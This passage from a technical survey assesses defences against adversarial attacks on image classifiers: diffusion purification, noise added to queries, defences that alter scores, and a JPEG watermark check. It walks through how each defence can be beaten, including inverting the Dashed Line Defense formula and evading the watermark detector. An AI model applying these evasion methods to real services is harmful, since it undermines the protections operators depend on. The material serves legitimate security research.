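DiffPure gives a different result each time, and most early tests purified the final adversarial image only once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that such tests ignore an attacker who submits the same image again. Kassis and colleagues therefore purified ten copies at each attack step and counted the attack as successful if any copy fooled the classifier. By this measure, DiffPure kept only 17.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 39.45% when the label was decided by a majority vote over the ten copies. On ImageNet, with eight copies and perturbations of up to 4/255, the figures for one of the classifiers were 12.11% and 29.69%.

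The stricter measure partly counts failures that happen by chance. An attack of 100 steps with ten copies per step has up to 1,000 chances to succeed, so even if the defence failed on only 0.5% of copies, the attack would almost certainly succeed at least once. The 17.19% figure therefore applies to a service that lets attackers retry freely, and is too pessimistic for one that allows a single attempt. Voting is the better defence in either case, but ten votes require ten full purifications.

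Ordinary attacks alter neighbouring pixels independently, producing fine patterns that the added noise easily masks. Kassis and colleagues designed a low-frequency attack that uses learned filters to spread its changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels. Instead of limiting the size of the pixel changes, it limits LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing their features inside a neural network. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy was between 0% and 3.13%, depending on the classifier, with voting over 128 copies on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet.

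This result is not directly comparable with the others, because the attack may change some pixels by more than 8/255, but it is still a realistic threat to an operator if people do not notice the changes. The attack also reduced an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure to 0.78%. *TARO* (2026) confirms that a newer version of DiffPure falls to 0.0% under the same attack, and reports that its own purifier, which optimises the image at test time, remains substantially more robust.

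Even careful recent tests may not have used the strongest possible attack. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) attacks purifiers that clean web-page images for AI agents, using exact gradients through every denoising step. Extending the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 2.5 points and another's by 15. A budget of 128/255 is enough to turn the whole page a uniform grey, yet at that budget the two purifiers still had 30% and 35% accuracy on ten pages. Some of that accuracy may come from guessing, but the attack may also have missed perturbations that would have succeeded.

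### Does the purifier escape the invariance trade-off?

Gao and colleagues count DiffPure among the defences that fit the setting they study, so their trade-off between robustness and invariance should apply to it. A perfect purifier would avoid the trade-off by leaving clean images alone and restoring each adversarial image to its original, so it would change the classifier's answer only to correct a mistake. Their theorem does not cover such a purifier, because the defence in the theorem only adds a random number to every input.

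Real purifiers do not restore the original image, however. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that purification increased the $L_2$ distance between CIFAR-10 images and their adversarial versions from 1.08 to 3.64. Purification also made the adversarial images less similar to the originals on a standard measure of structural similarity.

Liu and Wei tested purification on many slightly altered copies of one image, which lay about 1.00 from their centre. Purifying every copy with the same random draws reduced this distance to 0.24, while using new draws for each copy increased it to 3.28. Purification therefore shrinks the differences between versions of an image, including the attacker's changes, but also moves the result in a random direction. The shrinking protects the classifier even if the attacker knows everything, but the random movement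 helps only while the attacker cannot predict it.

Liu and Wei separated the two effects by giving the attacker the exact random draws that the defence would use.

| Collection and attack | Draws unknown | Draws unknown, with EOT | Draws known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD, budget 8/255 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, BPDA, budget 4/255 | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

The accuracy that remains when the attacker knows the random draws does not depend on randomness, so the trade-off with invariance does not apply to it. It has a different trade-off, because a purifier that removes more of the perturbation also removes more detail. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against this attacker rose from 8.6% at $t^*=0.05$ to 35.3% at $t^*=0.15$, but clean accuracy falls as $t^*$ increases. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also tested an attacker who knew the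 draws, and Liu and Wei cite its result as 16.8%.

Liu and Wei treat the rest of the measured robustness as gradient masking. That judgment is too harsh when the noise draws are fresh and secret, because no real attacker could then carry out the attack in the last column. But the protection lasts only until someone finds a perturbation that works across most draws.

Gao and colleagues' model also predicts that voting returns the classifier to its undefended state. But DiffPure kept 39.45% accuracy with voting, whereas AutoAttack reduces a similar undefended classifier's accuracy to zero. The theorem therefore does not rule out diffusion purification, but its argument against relying on randomness still applies to that part of the defence. The classifier already gives the right answer for most clean images whatever random noise is drawn. An attacker can look for a perturbation that works just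 as reliably across draws, and the low-frequency attack found one for nearly every image.

### Faster purifiers

Purification takes far longer than classification. In Nie and colleagues' tests, classifying an ImageNet photograph took 0.062 seconds without DiffPure and 17.14 seconds with it, 276 times as long. They concluded that the method was unsuitable for real-time tasks. The table gives measured times per image.

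| Purifier | Image | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 100 steps | CIFAR-10 | NVIDIA V100 | 10.56 s |
| DiffPure, 150 steps | ImageNet | NVIDIA V100 | 17.14 s |
| Multi-round purifier | Not specified | NVIDIA RTX 3090 | over 36 s |
| MimicDiffusion | ImageNet | NVIDIA RTX 4090 | 156 s |
| One-step distilled purifier | ImageNet | "NVIDIA F40" | 0.1 s |
| One-step distilled purifier | Face, 1024 × 1024 pixels | "NVIDIA F40" | 0.5 s |

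Lee and Kim designed the multi-round purifier, which repeats the process with gradually increasing noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) timed it at more than an hour for 100 images. The MimicDiffusion figure comes from the method's designers, as cited in *ZeroPur* (2024). The one-step purifier is from *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024). "F40" is probably a misprint for another card.

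Taking fewer, larger denoising steps without adding fresh noise can save time. *VideoPure* (2025) tested this on video recognition with an RTX 3090. The time fell from 37.8 to 3.0 seconds, but the average defence score fell from 70.6% to 49.8%. Nie and colleagues had seen a larger loss on CIFAR-10 when they removed the randomness from denoising but kept $t^*$ the same. Accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly.

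Distillation goes further by training a network to do the work of many denoising steps in one. In its designers' tests, the one-step purifier was more robust than DiffPure. Under an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, accuracy rose from 16.6% to 34.1% with one classifier and by 5 to 9 points with five others. But the designers describe their model as deterministic and tested it without EOT, so it should gain little from the randomness that provided much of DiffPure's measured robustness. *TARO* reports 0.0% accuracy for a different one-step denoiser under the low-frequency attack, the same as for the multi-step version.

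A neural image compressor, which discards fine detail when it encodes a picture, can replace the diffusion model. *Keep It Real* timed one such compressor at 1.5 seconds per 100 images, which made it at least 2,400 times faster than Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier on the same task. Under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, the compressor kept 35.9% accuracy, compared with 42.2% for the diffusion purifier. Its accuracy on clean images was also 4.5 points lower. Ten steps is a weak test, though, and in a small experiment with a budget of 8/255, the diffusion purifier kept only about 20% accuracy.

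Faster purifiers are also easier to attack. If a purifier takes one step instead of 100, an attacker can compute an exact gradient with ordinary software and modest memory, and can run many more attack steps in the same time. A purifier fast enough for live use therefore removes most of the obstacles that made early tests of DiffPure unreliable and made real attacks require more computation.

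## Noise against attackers who query a public prediction service

The defences described so far mostly had to withstand attackers with a copy of the model. An online prediction service usually keeps its model private, so attackers have to work from its answers. Noise too weak to disrupt a finished adversarial example can still hinder these attackers, because it distorts the measurements they need to find one.

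### Finding a direction from the answers

Suppose the service returns a score for every label. Let $f(x)$ be the margin, the score of the true label minus the highest other score. The attacker wants to push it below zero. Without the gradient, they can measure a slope by submitting two nearby images, $x$ and $x+\mu u$, where $u$ is a random direction and $\mu$ is the step size:

$$g=\frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u$$

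One measurement gives little information about the gradient, because an image has as many independent directions as pixel values. The attacker can approximate the gradient by averaging $g$ over many random directions, then move the image against it. The NES (natural evolution strategies) attack works this way. In random search, the attacker doesn't estimate the gradient but tries a change, keeps it if the margin falls, and otherwise tries another. Square Attack is a very efficient version that changes square patches of the image.

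If the service returns only a label, the attacker can start from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original, keeping it just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The attacker makes small trial changes near the boundary and works out which way it faces from which changes flip the label.

### Noise on every query

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, and Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, studied the same simple defence, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to every incoming image. It takes one line of code. With a noise level of $\nu$, the attacker no longer measures $f(x+\mu u)-f(x)$ but

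$$f(x+\mu u+\nu v_1)-f(x+\nu v_2)$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are separate random draws.

The linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, with its 10,000 weights of ±0.05, shows how noise can hinder an attacker with little effect on ordinary predictions. Noise of 0.02 per pixel, about five grey steps, typically moves the example image's score of +2 by only 0.1, so the label stays the same. An attacker with a step size of 0.001 has to detect a difference in score of about 0.005. The noise in the two answers adds a random difference of about 0.14, 28 times as large, so the attacker correctly judges whether a step lowered the score only 51% of the time.

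### The attacker's step size

The attacker can take larger steps to produce larger differences. For the linear classifier, the noise multiplies the number of measurements needed for a given accuracy by

$$1+2\Big(\frac{\nu}{\mu}\Big)^2$$

With noise of 0.02, this factor is 801 for a step of 0.001, 3 for a step of 0.02 and 1.3 for a step of 0.05. Large steps don't make the attacker's slope estimate less accurate on a linear classifier, which has the same slope everywhere, but they do on a deep network, where the slope changes along the step. On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues found that increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%. The defence therefore needs noise larger than the steps that still work well. When noise and step were both 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10.

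Their main theorem covers any model whose output changes no faster than some fixed rate. It gives an upper bound on the number of queries, proportional to $(\nu/\mu+\sqrt2/2)^2$, which grows with the ratio much as the linear formula does. This guarantees that the attack will make progress within a certain number of queries, but a defender needs a lower bound on the number required for the attack to succeed. *Dashed Line Defense* also raises this objection.

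### What the noise achieved

Qin and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with up to 10,000 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 0.05 per pixel. They tuned the attacker's step size and let the attacker average the responses to up to ten repeated queries. The table gives each attack's success rate, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. The Bandit attack estimates gradients and reuses information from earlier steps.

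| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandit | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 100% (1,032) | 98.0% (329) | 100% (77) |
| Noise of 0.02 | 73.0% | 75.5% (3,042) | 46.4% (391) | 89.9% (82) |
| Noise of 0.05, network trained on noise | 71.2% | 57.9% (2,489) | 39.7% (496) | 85.4% (1,010) |
| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 27.6% (2,113) | 58.4% (1,092) | 84.1% (1,109) |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 58.2% | 13.6% (2,557) | 19.0% (448) | 61.4% (1,306) |

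Noise of 0.02 reduced accuracy by less than two points and halved the success rate of the Bandit attack. But an attacker can choose the Square attack instead, which still succeeded on nine images in ten, usually within 100 queries. Noise protected the adversarially trained network more, though that network had already lost 13 points of clean accuracy.

Byun and colleagues reported much better protection. Noise of 0.01 lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 75.5% and the average success of six attacks from 87.9% to 10.0%, with 20,000 queries per image. The six attacks did not include Square, and none of them averaged repeated queries.

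The noise was especially effective against the three of the six attacks that used only labels. The success rate of HopSkipJump, one of the strongest, fell from 99.6% to 8.4%. Label-only attacks work close to the decision boundary, where a small disturbance can flip the label. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.01 changed the label on about a quarter of the queries from these attacks, but on only 2% of clean images.

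Both teams ran their main experiments on research classifiers, not on a commercial service. A real service might round its scores or limit queries, which would make these attacks harder whether or not it added noise.

### Averaging repeated queries

An attacker can submit the same image $m$ times and average the answers, which is the query version of EOT. The noise in the average falls by a factor of $\sqrt m$, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many queries. In the linear example, where the noise was 28 times the signal, the attacker needs 800 repeats of each image to reduce the noise to the size of the signal, and even then misjudges one step in four. Comparing two images therefore takes 1,600 queries, and an attack of 1,000 steps would take 1.6 million.

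Repeating a query is often not the best use of it, however. Suppose the attacker can afford $N$ slope measurements in total and repeats each direction $m$ times, which leaves $N/m$ different directions. For a linear classifier with $n$ pixels and weights $w$, the expected squared error of the estimated gradient is about

$$\frac nN\big(m\|w\|^2+s^2\big)$$

where $s^2$ is the variance that the noise adds to one measured slope. The second term doesn't depend on $m$, because repeats and new directions average out the noise equally well. The first term grows with $m$, because fewer directions give a less complete picture of the gradient. The attacker should therefore measure each direction once. Since $s^2=2\|w\|^2(\nu/\mu)^2$, this also gives the factor of $1+2(\nu/\mu)^2$ above.

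Experiments with a fixed total of 10,000 queries per image partly support this. On ImageNet, with noise of 0.02 and a step of 0.001, Qin and colleagues found that averaging ten repeats slightly lowered NES's success rate, from 23.8% to 21.9%, but raised Square's from 64.7% to 82.9%. Square uses random search, which compares each candidate with the best one so far, so one lucky reading can block real improvements for a long time. Averaging makes such readings rarer, which probably explains the difference.

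Label-only attacks gained less from repeating queries. Byun and colleagues found that, with 200,000 queries on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump succeeded against the defence on 31.0% of images using single answers and 46.6% using the majority label from 20 repeats. Without the defence, it succeeded on 89.2% with 10,000 queries.

Neither team's argument that averaging has a theoretical limit is convincing. Qin and colleagues proved a second upper bound with a term that grows with the noise and remains however many times the attacker repeats a query. But with unlimited repeats, the attacker sees the exact average of $f$ over the noise. That average changes no faster than $f$ itself, so the term must remain because the bound is loose.

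Byun and colleagues point out that the average of the noisy answers can differ from the true output. For the function $F(x)=x^\top x$, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each of the $n$ coordinates of $x$ adds $n\sigma^2$ to the average. But this offset is the same at every $x$, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one average from another. More generally, the attacker wants to fool the noisy service, and the average answer describes how that service behaves.

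### Fixing the noise for each image

An operator could make repeated queries of the same image useless by computing the noise from the image and a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same noise. The attacker would then change one pixel by one grey step to get a new draw. In the linear example, that changes the true score by only 0.0002, a small fraction of the 0.005 the attacker is trying to measure, so the attacker can average over thousands of these slightly altered images.

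Gradient estimation doesn't need this trick, because each new direction produces a different image with its own noise. As calculated above, single measurements in new directions work at least as well as repeated measurements. The main theorem of Qin and colleagues also uses one noisy answer per point, so it applies to fixed noise too.

The operator might instead give neighbouring images nearly the same noise. Then $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly equal, and the attacker measures approximately $f(x+\mu u+\nu v)-f(x+\nu v)$, which gives an accurate slope at a slightly shifted image. Fixing the noise therefore removes the easiest form of averaging but does not prevent the attack, because the attacker can still average out noise that differs between neighbours, and any noise they share mostly cancels in the subtraction.

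### Changing the scores instead of the image

Three defences from 2026 alter the scores but not the image or the predicted label, so they need no input preprocessing and do not reduce accuracy on clean images.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the model's raw scores by one random positive number, drawn anew for each query. If two labels have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, a multiplier of 0.5 changes them to 0.55 and 0.45, while a multiplier of 10 changes them to 0.98 and 0.02. The labels keep their order, but the margin between them varies from query to query. On ImageNet, multipliers between 0.5 and 10 reduced the Square attack's success rate to 59.6%, compared with 75.5% for input noise of 0.02.

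Averaging weakens this defence as well. On CIFAR-10, Square's success rate rose from 40.5% with single queries to 55.5% when each query was repeated ten times, and reached 74.1% in a separate test with 100 repeats. Input noise of 0.01 was a weaker defence, with Square succeeding 82.7% of the time at ten repeats. The random multiplier also makes the reported confidence less reliable, increasing the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy from 2.7 to 4.0 percentage points.

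An attacker may not need averaging at all. If $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the three highest raw scores, the ratio

$$\frac{z_1-z_2}{z_1-z_3}$$

is the same for every multiplier, because the multiplier appears in both the top and the bottom. It reaches zero exactly when the second label catches up with the first, so an attacker can minimise it in place of the margin. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled raw scores, which is all this attack requires. Their adaptive tests used only averaging. If the service returns probabilities instead, the attacker can use their logarithms, unless large multipliers have rounded the smaller ones to zero.

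*Dashed Line Defense* randomises nothing. It replaces the true margin $L$ with a misleading one according to a fixed rule. The rule divides the margins into intervals of length $\tau$. In an interval that starts at $b$, it reports one of two values:

$$b+h\tau+(1-h)(L-b)\qquad\text{or}\qquad b+h\tau-h(L-b)$$

As the true margin falls, the first value falls and the second rises. The rule switches between them in narrow strips. With the default settings of $\tau=6$ and $h=0.3$, true margins of 3.1, 2.9 and 2.8 become 0.87, 3.83 and 0.96. An attacker who has reached 3.1 sees 0.87 and rejects the two better images because their margins appear higher. Every other smaller positive margin also appears higher than 0.87, so the search gets stuck.

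The paper tests this with 2,500 Square queries per image on ImageNet photographs that the model classified correctly. With the defence, a WideResNet-50 kept 72.3% accuracy, compared with 1.6% without it. The paper also tries attack tactics such as reversing direction when the search stalls. The most successful tactic, which sometimes accepted a worse-looking image, lowered accuracy to 60.9%. With input noise of 0.02, accuracy was 53.1% against the most successful of the same tactics.

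None of these tactics uses the formula, which is reversible. Within each interval, the first value is never below $b+h\tau$ and the second is never above it. An attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can therefore tell which value they received and solve for $L$. In the example, 0.87 is below 1.8, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.87)/0.3 = 3.1. One query is enough, so the protection depends on keeping $\tau$ and $h$ secret. Choosing between the two values at random would not help, because the attacker could repeat the query until both had appeared. If the two values are equally likely, this takes three queries on average (the paper gives five).

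The third defence alters the scores to mislead the attacker about which way to change the image. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) calculate how each score responds to each pixel, then adjust the returned probabilities so that their apparent gradient points away from the real one. The method has no random step, so an attacker gains nothing by averaging repeated queries. It needs access to the model's internals and adds about 15% to the time per prediction. It also distorts the scores more than random scaling or input noise does. On ImageNet, the changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 per image on average, compared with 0.33 for random scaling and 0.11 for input noise.

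With 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, gradient confusion reduced the Square attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%, while random scaling reduced it to 47.3%. On an ImageNet model, the better of two adaptive attacks (averaging and reversing direction) succeeded on 30.1% of images against gradient confusion and 36.2% against random scaling. But ordinary Square reached 33.8% on the same kind of model, so the adaptive attacks were probably too weak to be a serious test.

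The measured angles also suggest that the defence slows attacks more than it blocks them. Over 100 Square steps on ten CIFAR-10 images, the apparent gradient differed from the true one by about 25° to 28° on average. The slope in a direction 27° from the true gradient is still 89% of the steepest slope. The chance of misjudging whether a small random step helps the attack is the angle divided by 180°, or 15% at 27°, compared with 50% for guessing. An attacker with more than 1,000 queries could probably compensate for these errors.

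None of the three defences hinders a label-only attack, because they leave the labels unchanged. HopSkipJump succeeded 99.6% of the time against an undefended ResNet-50 within 20,000 queries, and it would do as well against a service that relied on any of them. A service that returns only labels reveals less than one that uses any of the three, so they are useful only where customers need the scores.

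### Examples built on another model

Adding noise to queries disrupts an attacker's comparisons between the service's answers. An attacker who builds an adversarial example on a substitute model makes those comparisons offline, then submits the finished image once. To stop this attack, the noise would have to undo the perturbation, and it is far too weak to do so. In the linear example, the attacked image's score stays close to −3.

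Qin and colleagues left transfer attacks out of their study, arguing that attackers rarely have the service's training data. Byun and colleagues did not expect noise to stop such attacks, and tested a hybrid that chooses the directions of its queries using substitute models trained on only a small, separate set of images. This attack succeeded on every image without a defence and on 61.2% with noise of 0.01. It reached 61.2% within 5,000 queries and gained nothing from another 15,000, which suggests that most of its success came from the substitutes' gradients.

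An attacker can also get training data from the service by submitting unlabelled images, then train a substitute on the answers. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) distorts the returned probabilities to make such copying fail, but keeps the predicted label. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the substitute's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. A substitute trained on the labels alone lost no accuracy, so an attacker can ignore the scores. The same is true of the three score-changing defences above.

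Copying a model takes many queries, but determined attackers can make them. Ullah and Khojasteh cite a campaign to copy Anthropic's language model Claude, which generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is enough for 1,600 attacks of 10,000 queries each.

A service that uses noise therefore also needs a model that resists transferred examples. The hybrid attack succeeded 81.6% of the time against adversarial training alone, a worse result than with noise alone. Combining the two defences lowered the success rate to 42.4%, and most of those successes were on images the model misclassified before any attack. Excluding those images, the success rate was 16.4%.

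## A secret watermark in every trusted image

Adding noise to queries does little against an adversarial example that the attacker built on another model. A watermark check can catch such an image because it tests for alterations, whichever model the attacker used. In Sun and Yang's scheme for JPEG photographs, an encoder hides secret bits in each trusted photograph, and a detector rejects any photograph in which more than 1% of those bits are wrong.

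The scheme depends on marking every image before an attacker can access it, which Sun and Yang consider realistic for cameras in factories and self-driving cars. The adaptive attackers in their tests know the classifier and exactly how the encoder and detector work, but they don't know the secret and see only the marked version of each image.

### Hiding bits in a JPEG block

JPEG compression separates brightness from colour and divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) then converts the 64 brightness values in a block into 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, and the patterns range from uniform brightness, which represents the block's average, to a fine checkerboard. JPEG saves space by rounding each coefficient to a multiple of a step size, which loses detail. A quality setting from 1 to 100 determines the step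 sizes, with larger steps at lower quality.

Sun and Yang put the mark in the 16 lowest brightness frequencies. They attacked 100,000 blocks using FGSM with a budget of 8/255 and found most of the perturbation at those frequencies, so an attack is likely to damage the mark. For each block, a secret key picks five of the 16 coefficients. Four of them carry one watermark bit each, and the fifth serves as a reference. There are 4,368 ways to pick five coefficients out of 16, so the choice takes 13 bits of key. The four watermark bits and one "switch" bit bring the secret to 18 bits per block. A photograph of 512 by 384 pixels has 3,072 blocks and carries 12,288 watermark bits.

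The encoder treats each carrier coefficient as follows:

1. Divide the coefficient by the step size for JPEG quality 50 and round to a whole number.
2. Do the same for the reference coefficient, write the result in binary and take its second-last or third-last digit as the reference bit. The switch bit decides which.
3. Compare the watermark bit with the reference bit. Write 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ.
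4. Put that digit in place of the last binary digit of the carrier's whole number.
5. Multiply by the step size again, then round to a multiple of the smaller step that the image file already uses.

Suppose a carrier has the value 75, its step size at quality 50 is 11, and the reference bit and the watermark bit are both 1. Dividing 75 by 11 gives 6.8, which rounds to 7. Because the two bits are equal, the last binary digit must be 0, so the encoder changes 7 to 6. Multiplying 6 by the step size gives a new value of 66. If the file uses a step of 5 for this coefficient, the encoder stores the nearest multiple, 65.

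The detector divides 65 by 11, gets 5.9 and rounds to 6. The last binary digit of 6 is 0, which means that the watermark bit equals the reference bit, so the detector reads a 1. Storing 65 instead of 66 did not change the result because rounding to a step of $q$ moves a value by at most $q/2$. If $q$ is smaller than the quality-50 step, the detector's rounding returns to the right multiple. An untouched marked image therefore always passes if the original file had a quality above 50.

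Now an attacker changes the coefficient. The detector reads 6 for any value between 60.5 and 71.5, so adding 5 to reach 70 leaves the bit intact. Adding 8 gives 73, which rounds to 7 and flips the bit. Subtracting 5 also flips the bit, because the stored value of 65 was slightly below 66, the middle of the range, and 60 falls outside it. Adding 22, which is two whole steps, gives 87. This rounds to 8, another even number, so the detector misses the change.

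One carrier is therefore a poor check, but the detector reads thousands. If an attack randomly moved every pixel up or down by 8 grey levels, the coefficients would typically change by about 8, and roughly 45% of carriers with a step of 11 would flip, well above the 1% limit.

### Tests on 1,000 photographs

Sun and Yang chose 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network ResNet50V2 classified correctly before and after marking. They attacked that network with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, targeting a randomly chosen wrong label each time. One attacker ignored the defence. A second used a known technique to make the perturbation survive JPEG compression, and a third adjusted the finished image so that the mark stayed intact.

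In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of attacked images that the detector rejected. The second is the share that it accepted and the network then labelled differently from the marked original. (The text of the paper defines the detection rate as the share of attacked images that the detector accepts, but the results make sense only as the share it rejects.)

| Attack | Ignores the defence | Survives compression | Keeps the mark intact |
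|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 2/255 | 99.7% / 0.2% | 99.8% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.1% |
| FGSM, budget 4/255 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| FGSM, budget 8/255 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 1.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 34.1% / 4.7% | 38.4% / 25.3% | 0% / 0% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack is the hardest to detect because its changes are so small that most carriers stay within half a step of where they were. When the attacker ignored the defence, the detector missed two images in three, but few of these were harmful because JPEG compression usually destroys such small perturbations. When the attacker made the perturbations survive compression, the harmful share rose to 25.3%.

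A better-tuned attack might succeed more often. Sun and Yang set the attack's confidence parameter to zero, so that it would seek the smallest possible change, and called this the worst case for the detector. But the attacker needs images that both pass the detector and change the label. The detector accepted 61.6% of the second attacker's images, and well over half of those kept their original label. A slightly larger perturbation might have changed the labels of more of these images than the detector would have caught.

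Lowering the limit on wrong bits helps considerably against this attack:

| Wrong bits allowed | Images rejected | Accepted with a changed label |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38.4% | 25.3% |
| 0.75% | 54.6% | 16.7% |
| 0.5% | 67.5% | 12.3% |
| 0.25% | 85.1% | 5.8% |

### What honest images go through

With a lower limit, the mark also withstands less ordinary processing. Sun and Yang compressed marked images repeatedly, each time at a random quality of 50 or above, and measured the average share of wrong bits. It was 0.07% after one round, 0.82% after two, 2.1% after three and 3.8% after five. The average image therefore fails after three rounds if the limit is 1%, and the mark reliably withstands only one round if the limit is 0.25%.

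The rounding argument shows that one round of saving is safe, but it doesn't cover later rounds because it assumes the value starts at an exact multiple of the quality-50 step. After the first rounding, the value is no longer an exact multiple, and further rounding errors can add up until the detector misreads it. In the example, the encoder stored 66 as 65. Saving the image again with a step of 9 changes the value to 63, which the detector still reads as 6. Saving it once more with a step of 10 changes it to 60, which the detector reads as 5, even though every step was smaller than 11.

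After two rounds of compression, an average of 0.82% of bits are wrong, which is so close to the 1% limit that a fair share of individual images could exceed it. Sun and Yang define a false positive rate for recompressed images but report only the average number of wrong bits. An operator who controls the whole path from camera to classifier can avoid extra rounds of compression, but three rounds would not be unusual for photographs that pass through messaging apps and websites.

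The other drawbacks are modest. The mark changes pixels by just under three grey levels on average, which people do not notice. Over the full ImageNet validation set, it lowered accuracy by 0.49 points for ResNet50V2, 1.22 for MobileNetV2 and 0.19 for InceptionV3. Embedding took about 0.3 seconds per image in Python on one 4.5 GHz processor. That is about nine times too slow for a camera that records 30 images a second, though compiled code would probably be much faster.

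### Keeping the mark intact

The third attacker got every image past the detector but, because of the reference bit, did almost no harm. Without that bit, the watermark bits would be in the last binary digits of the carriers. An attacker who didn't know which coefficients were carriers could preserve the last digit of all 16 and still make changes of two steps, or 22 in the example. With the reference bit, any of the 16 might be the reference, and the digit that matters might be the second-last or the third-last. The attacker therefore has to preserve three digits in all 16 coefficients, which makes the smallest possible change eight steps, or 88.

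Such a change is too large for the usual budgets. Each DCT coefficient is a weighted sum of 64 pixels, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. If no pixel changes by more than 8 grey levels, no coefficient can change by more than

$$\sqrt{64}\times 8=64$$

In the standard JPEG table for quality 50, the steps at these 16 frequencies range from 10 to 40, so eight steps are at least 80. An attack that stays within 8 grey levels and preserves the three digits must therefore leave the rounded values of all 16 coefficients unchanged. Sun and Yang observe that the adjustment essentially undoes the perturbation.

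The test was weaker than it looks, because the attacker applied this constraint only at the end. PGD first built a perturbation from all the frequencies, and the adjustment then removed the part the attack relied on most. A stronger attacker would hold the 16 rounded values fixed from the start and search for the best perturbation among the remaining coefficients. The mark never uses the 48 higher-frequency brightness coefficients in each block or either of the two colour channels. If the file stores colour at full resolution, the attacker can therefore change 176 of the 192 coefficients in a block.

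That search might still fail. Shrinking a large photograph to the network's input size removes many of its higher frequencies, and the perturbation also has to survive the detector's rounding. The colour channels keep their low frequencies through the shrinking, so they look like the more promising route. Sun and Yang did not test such an attack, so the 1.5% figure is little evidence of what a capable attacker could achieve.

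### Using up the allowed errors

The attacker doesn't have to preserve every bit either, because the detector tolerates 122 wrong bits in the 512 by 384 photograph. The key hides which coefficients carry the watermark bits, but an attacker can predict how many bits an alteration will break. They have the marked image and their altered copy, so they can see which binary digits changed at each of the 16 frequencies. Whether a watermark bit flips depends only on those changes and on the choice of coefficients, not on the bit's secret value. Averaging over all possible choices gives the expected share of wrong bits, $B(x')$.

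The real share will be close to the expected one, because the photograph has thousands of blocks. If each block has its own random choice and the expected share is 0.6%, the typical deviation is at most 0.14 percentage points, and the image almost always passes a limit of 1%. An attacker can therefore search for the perturbation that maximises

$$L(f(x'),y)-\lambda B(x')$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss, as before, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the attack avoids wrong bits. The attacker would use a smooth approximation for the rounding, as attackers of BaRT did. This attack lies between the second and third attackers in the tests, and it needs neither the key nor any access to the detector.

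An attacker could also concentrate the damage in one place. The detector pools errors from the whole image, and an attacker who completely rewrites a block still gets about half of its four bits right by chance. In the example, they could rewrite about 61 blocks before reaching the limit, which is 2% of the photograph, or the area of a square with sides of 62 pixels. With the strictest limit, the sides shrink to about 31 pixels. The study did not test whether a patch of either size could change the label, since all three of its attacks spread their changes over the image. The operator could count errors separately in each region, but a region with few bits would fail more often by chance after legitimate recompression.

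The marked values also leak part of the key. With steps of 11 and 5, a carrier can hold 0, 10, 20, 35, 45, 55 or 65, which are the multiples of 5 nearest to multiples of 11. It can never hold 5, 15, 25, 30, 40, 50 or 60. An attacker who finds a 60 at some frequency knows that this frequency is not a carrier in that block. One image reveals only a little, especially since many coefficients are zero. But if the operator reused the same key for every image, the attacker could keep ruling out frequencies until only the four carriers remained. A new key for each image prevents this, but the detector must then know which key belongs to which image.

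### Questioning the detector

So far the attacker has worked without asking the detector anything. Researchers on copyright watermarks had long studied attackers who do ask. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, pointed out that this work and the work on adversarial examples had developed much the same attacks and defences without noticing each other. A watermark detector is a classifier with two labels, "marked" and "unmarked". In an oracle attack, the attacker submits altered copies of a marked image $\tilde x$ and uses the yes-or-no answers to find the smallest change $t$ that erases the mark:

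$$\min_t\ d(t)\quad\text{such that}\quad g(\tilde x+t)=-1$$

Here $d$ measures the size of the change and $g$ is the detector, which returns +1 for marked images and −1 for the rest. Replacing $g$ with an image classifier turns this into a query attack that uses only labels. In watermark estimation, which is more ambitious, the attacker uses the detector's outputs to reconstruct the mark and can then add it to other images.

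Erasing the mark gains nothing against Sun and Yang's scheme except the rejection of an honest image. Their attacker has to satisfy two conditions at once, changing the classifier's label while the detector still returns +1:

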